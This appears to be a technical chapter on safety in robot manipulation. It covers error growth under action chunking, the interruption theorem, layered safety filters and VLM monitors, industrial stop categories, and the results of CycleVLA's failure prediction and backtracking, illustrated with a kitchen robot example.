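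Using new images more often doesn't ensure that a robot corrects its errors. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to one action and measured how far the robot's path moved from the original. If the error grows or shrinks at a steady rate $\lambda$, its size after $j$ steps is

$$e_j \approx e_0\,\exp(\lambda j)$$

Goyal counted an error as growing if the fitted rate would at least double it over 24 steps, and as shrinking if the rate would at least halve it. The rate also had to be statistically clear.

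Across twelve simulated tasks, when the robot carried on without replanning, errors grew in 3% to 31% of starting states, depending on the task, and shrank in at most 5.5%. Over only the first eight steps, errors grew in 40% to 85% of starting states, because they tended to grow quickly and then level off. In one lifting task, the median error growth rate for the policy's own chunks was 0.09 per step, enough to double an error in eight steps.

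Goyal repeated the test with replanning after every step on the ten tasks that had a trained policy. Replanning often stopped the error from clearly growing but rarely made it shrink. Only 3 to 88 starting states per task showed a clear decrease, compared with hundreds that did not.

This is compatible with Zeng and colleagues' results, because a robot can follow a slightly different path and still finish its task. But R1 concerns the path itself. If the gripper is due to pass 1 cm from the burner zone, an error that persists without growing could take it into the zone. Frequent replanning therefore does not replace the need to measure the gripper's distance from the flame.

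Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM-Chunk*, describe a way to react during a chunk without calling the VLA again:

1. The VLA samples several possible chunks.
2. A small model predicts the state after each action in each chunk.
3. At every step, the system compares the current observation with these predictions.
4. The robot takes its next action from the chunk with the closest prediction.

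With five chunks, the small model's part of this took about 3 milliseconds, while $\pi_{0.5}$ needed 195 milliseconds to produce one chunk. In a separate test, a real arm had to insert a can into a container that a person was moving. The method raised the number of successful trials from 2 of 20 to 13 of 20.

When the method sampled 10 to 20 chunks on a remote computer, it succeeded only 30 to 40% of the time. Inference then took 0.7 to 1.3 seconds, and Chen and colleagues think the extra delay cancelled out some of the benefit. The method also has no safety rule. It can choose only among movements the VLA has proposed, so if all of them cross the lit burner, the robot will too.

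### The interruption theorem

The case that Sutton and colleagues made for letting a robot switch options early rests on their interruption theorem.

Let $\mu$ be the high-level policy. $Q_\mu(s,o)$ is the value of continuing option $o$ from state $s$, and $V_\mu(s)$ is the value of letting $\mu$ choose again. Now change the options so that the robot ends $o$ whenever

$$Q_\mu(s,o) < V_\mu(s)$$

If $\mu'$ makes the same choices as $\mu$ but uses these interruptible options, then

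$$V_{\mu'}(s) \ge V_\mu(s) \quad\text{for every state } s$$

The new value is strictly higher wherever the robot has some chance of reaching an interruption. If an option depends on its history, the comparison uses the full history since the option began instead of just the current state.

To see why the theorem is true, suppose the robot interrupts one option and then returns to its original policy. Nothing changes before the interruption. At that point, the robot replaces a continuation worth $Q_\mu$ with a choice worth more, so the expected return can't fall. The same argument applies to every later option.

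In a simulated example, a robot crossed an open area by moving between landmarks. It took 600 steps when it had to reach each landmark before choosing the next, and 474 when it could switch early. The best possible path took 425.

The saving came from cutting corners, which can be dangerous. If a designer had placed the landmarks to lead an arm around a lit burner, the shorter path might cross the flame. The theorem would still hold, because it concerns only the value, which is higher for shorter paths.

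The kitchen rewards used earlier show the problem in numbers. Suppose the robot is on a detour around the burner with three steps left.

- Continue the detour: $-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 + 0.729 \times 10 = 4.58$
- Switch to the two-step route over the flame: 6.20, as calculated earlier

Interruption would send the gripper over the flame. A large enough penalty would prevent this switch, but the theorem guarantees only that the average result improves, so large gains in most runs could still outweigh violations in a few. A safety rule should therefore block an unsafe action regardless of its value.

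The theorem also assumes that the values are correct and that the robot can switch immediately. A learned policy has only estimates of the values, and a robot committed to a chunk has to finish it before it can switch.

### Fast filters and slow checks

A layered design gives urgent checks to fast software and leaves questions that need interpretation to a slower model. The fast layer can filter every action. For R1, it would allow an action only if the gripper could still stop before the burner zone. At a distance $d$ from the zone, this requires

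$$d > v\,t_{\text{response}} + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 0.25 m/s, with a response time of 0.12 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s², the gripper needs about 6 cm to stop. To stop within 3 cm, it would have to slow to 0.15 m/s. Without the filter, a monitor that checks every 6 seconds would need about 1.9 m of clearance, which is more than many robot arms can reach.

A VLM can check from images whether a bowl is clean or a burner is lit, which the filter can't do, and its answers can set the limits that the filter enforces. But if someone lights a second burner, the filter will allow the gripper above it until the slower VLM updates the limits. The filter should track the age of its information and slow the robot down when an update is overdue.

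*Retriever* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that makes this kind of timing explicit. A developer specifies how often each part of the system runs and which past data it may use. If data arrive late, the system can keep the last value for a limited time, mark it as expired or switch to a safe fallback.

In the example robot, a VLA produces action chunks about twice a second, and a controller turns them into motor commands 200 times a second. A planning VLM plans the next skills while the current one is still running. An execution monitor discards a new plan if the situation has changed too much since the VLM started planning. In a task where the robot had to find and use a spice, removing the progress signal from this monitor cut average progress from 73% to 12.5%, so the coordination helped the robot finish its work.

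These layers run at different speeds, but the fast one plays back the VLA's actions without filtering them. By default, the monitor also doesn't interrupt the current skill, so if a new plan arrives during the third step, the robot finishes that step before switching plans. This avoids needless changes, but a safety stop would need its own connection to the fast controller. Zhao and colleagues already have a similar mechanism that lets a human operator override the robot's actions during a skill.

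A slow check can still protect the robot if the check finishes before the dangerous action. In the kitchen, the gripper reaches the bowl 7 seconds after "grasp a clean bowl" begins. A VLM as slow as SurgeCount's would finish too late unless the robot waited. The monitor automaton for R2 already contains the open obligation, so it could block the contact immediately. The slower VLM would be useful for other checks, such as whether the robot has chosen the right bowl.

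Kim and colleagues warn in their survey of manipulation safety that making one layer safer doesn't make the whole system safe. They also consider methods for intervening when a robot is uncertain immature. A filter with a provable stopping distance is easier to justify than a VLM's judgement, but the proof covers only the hazards and positions the filter has been given.

### When stopping is dangerous

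Industrial robots have a protective stop, which a safeguard can trigger, for example when a sensor detects a person. The electrical standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, defines three ways to stop:

- **Category 0** cuts power to the motors immediately.
- **Category 1** brakes under control and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brakes under control and leaves the power on.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, required robots to have at least one protective stop of category 0 or 1. It allowed a category 2 stop as well if the robot monitored whether it stayed still. A new edition of the standard replaced the 2011 one in 2025.

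These categories describe how the arm stops, but whether the stop is safe also depends on what the robot is holding and where it is. If a gripper needs power to stay closed, cutting its power could make it drop the chicken.

Suppose a monitor for R1 sends a stop command only when `hot` becomes true. In the kitchen, the gripper crosses the burner zone in 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, at 0.25 m/s, so the zone is 10 cm across. After the command, the gripper travels 3 cm before it starts to brake and another 3 cm while braking. It stops 6 cm into the zone, above the flame, whereas without the command it would have kept moving and left the zone. The monitor should send the command at least 6 cm before the gripper reaches the zone. If it is too late for that, the robot should leave the zone by the shortest clear path and then stop.

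| Situation | What happens if the robot freezes | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| The empty gripper is above the cutting board | Nothing changes | Stop |
| The gripper is above the lit burner | It stays in the heat and keeps breaking R1 | Leave the zone, then stop |
| The gripper holds the chicken between the board and the pan | The chicken may fall if the grip weakens | Return it to the board or take it to the pan |
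| The unwashed gripper is 10 cm from the bowl | R2 remains unbroken | Stop, then wash the gripper |

A safe stopping point is a state where the robot can remain still without causing further harm. A subtask boundary is not always one. At step 1,000, the kitchen robot's gripper is empty and away from the flame, so the robot can wait. At step 500, the robot is holding the chicken and can wait for long only if its grip holds.

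A robot can't safely pause in the middle of some movements. In the pill task, the robot has to stop tipping the bottle as soon as one pill falls out. If it froze with the bottle tilted, more pills could follow, so the safe response is to turn the bottle upright. A designer needs to specify a safe ending for each subtask, and the step checks have to keep running while the robot carries out that ending.

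### Failure prediction and backtracking in CycleVLA

CycleVLA can send a robot back to an earlier subtask when a VLM predicts failure. The VLA that Ma and colleagues trained outputs a stop signal and a progress estimate with every action. The robot works as follows:

1. It carries out the subtask until estimated progress reaches 90%. A short confirmation filters out isolated high readings.
2. GPT-5.2 receives a view of the scene, a view from the wrist and the list of subtasks. It decides whether the robot should continue or go back.
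3. If the robot should continue, it finishes the subtask and waits for the stop signal before starting the next one.
4. If it should go back, GPT-5.2 chooses the earliest subtask that would restore what is missing. For example, it would choose the grasp if the robot had dropped the object.
5. The robot reverses its recorded movements until it reaches the pose where that subtask began.
6. The VLA samples eight possible action chunks from the new images. The robot executes the one with the smallest average distance from all eight, and then continues the subtask.

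Step 6 is called minimum Bayes risk decoding. It assumes that successful movements tend to resemble one another, so the most typical sample is more likely to work.

Reversing the arm doesn't put objects back. If the chicken has fallen onto the stove, it stays there, and the VLA has to find it in the new images. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the robot's movements are reversible. Like returning to a standard pose, reversing would also leave the kitchen robot's gripper contaminated and could take it back across the lit burner.

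When the check happens depends on how the designer divides the task. With the kitchen's four subtasks, the check at about step 950 comes after the robot has released the chicken. CycleVLA uses a finer division that separates moving from opening the gripper. This would put a check before the release, while the robot could still correct its position.

After three retries of the same subtask, the robot continues even if the VLM predicts failure again. This lets a test run finish, but a safety monitor should stop the robot at a safe point and request help.

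The main experiments used LIBERO, the simulated tabletop tasks. Ma and colleagues trained one policy on whole tasks and another on subtasks with the two extra outputs. They tested the second policy with and without correction, which separates the effect of the new training from the effect of checking and retrying.

| LIBERO task set | Trained on whole tasks | Trained on subtasks, no correction | Trained on subtasks, with correction |
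|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 91.7% | 91.1% | 97.6% |
| Object | 92.2% | 95.3% | 98.1% |
| Goal | 90.9% | 86.5% | 91.7% |
| Long | 88.4% | 84.4% | 93.6% |
| Average | 90.8% | 89.3% | 95.3% |

The new training alone lowered average success by 1.5 percentage points. Correction then added 6.0, so the complete system gained 4.5. Correction helped most on the long tasks, where it added 9.2 points. It also added 6.0 to 6.8 points for less-trained versions of the policy.

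A version based on $\pi_{0.5}$ improved from 96.9 to 98.5% on the same tasks. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as lighting, camera position and wording, it improved from 65.0 to 86.0%. The researchers don't report how the retrained policy performs there without correction, so it's unclear how much of the 21-point gain came from correction. Success with reworded instructions rose from 65.7 to 96.7%, perhaps partly because the VLM translated them into familiar subtasks.

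Ma and colleagues also changed one part of the system at a time.

| Version of CycleVLA | Average success on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 95.3% |
| Random choice of chunk after going back | 92.5% |
| Smaller VLM, LLaMA-3.2-11B | 92.8% |
| No stop signal or extra training on final actions | 91.1% |
| Most typical chunk used throughout, no VLM check | 96.9% |
| Run counted as failed when the VLM predicts failure | 79.7% |

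Backtracking and retrying with a random chunk accounts for about 3.2 of the 6.0 points from correction, and choosing the most typical chunk accounts for the other 2.8. The version with no VLM check had the highest success rate, although it needed about 2.2 times the inference time. Better action selection can therefore raise task success without any failure prediction, so the success rate is a poor measure of the check's quality.

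The last row gives a more direct measure of false alarms. Without correction, the policy succeeded in 89.3% of runs. When every predicted failure ended the run, only 79.7% succeeded, so the VLM predicted failure in roughly one in nine runs that would have succeeded. A false alarm does little harm if the robot only has to try again, but the same VLM would be a poor trigger for ending a task.

Correction also takes time. On one type of graphics processor, an average run took 215 seconds, including 68 seconds for VLM calls, extra sampling and backtracking. These added 46% to the 148 seconds of ordinary execution. The paper gives the overhead as about 30%, which is its share of the total time. On a faster processor, correction added 72% to ordinary execution time, because the VLM calls were no faster.

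The researchers ran 15 trials of each of three tasks on a real arm. The same policy succeeded in 36 of the 45 trials without correction and 41 with it, a difference that could be chance. They then moved or swapped objects during the task, and the robot recovered in about 80% of trials. They made each change just before the VLM's check, so its effects were still visible. This is a fair test of whether the VLM can recognise a misplaced object, but not of whether the system would catch an earlier error that left no visible trace.
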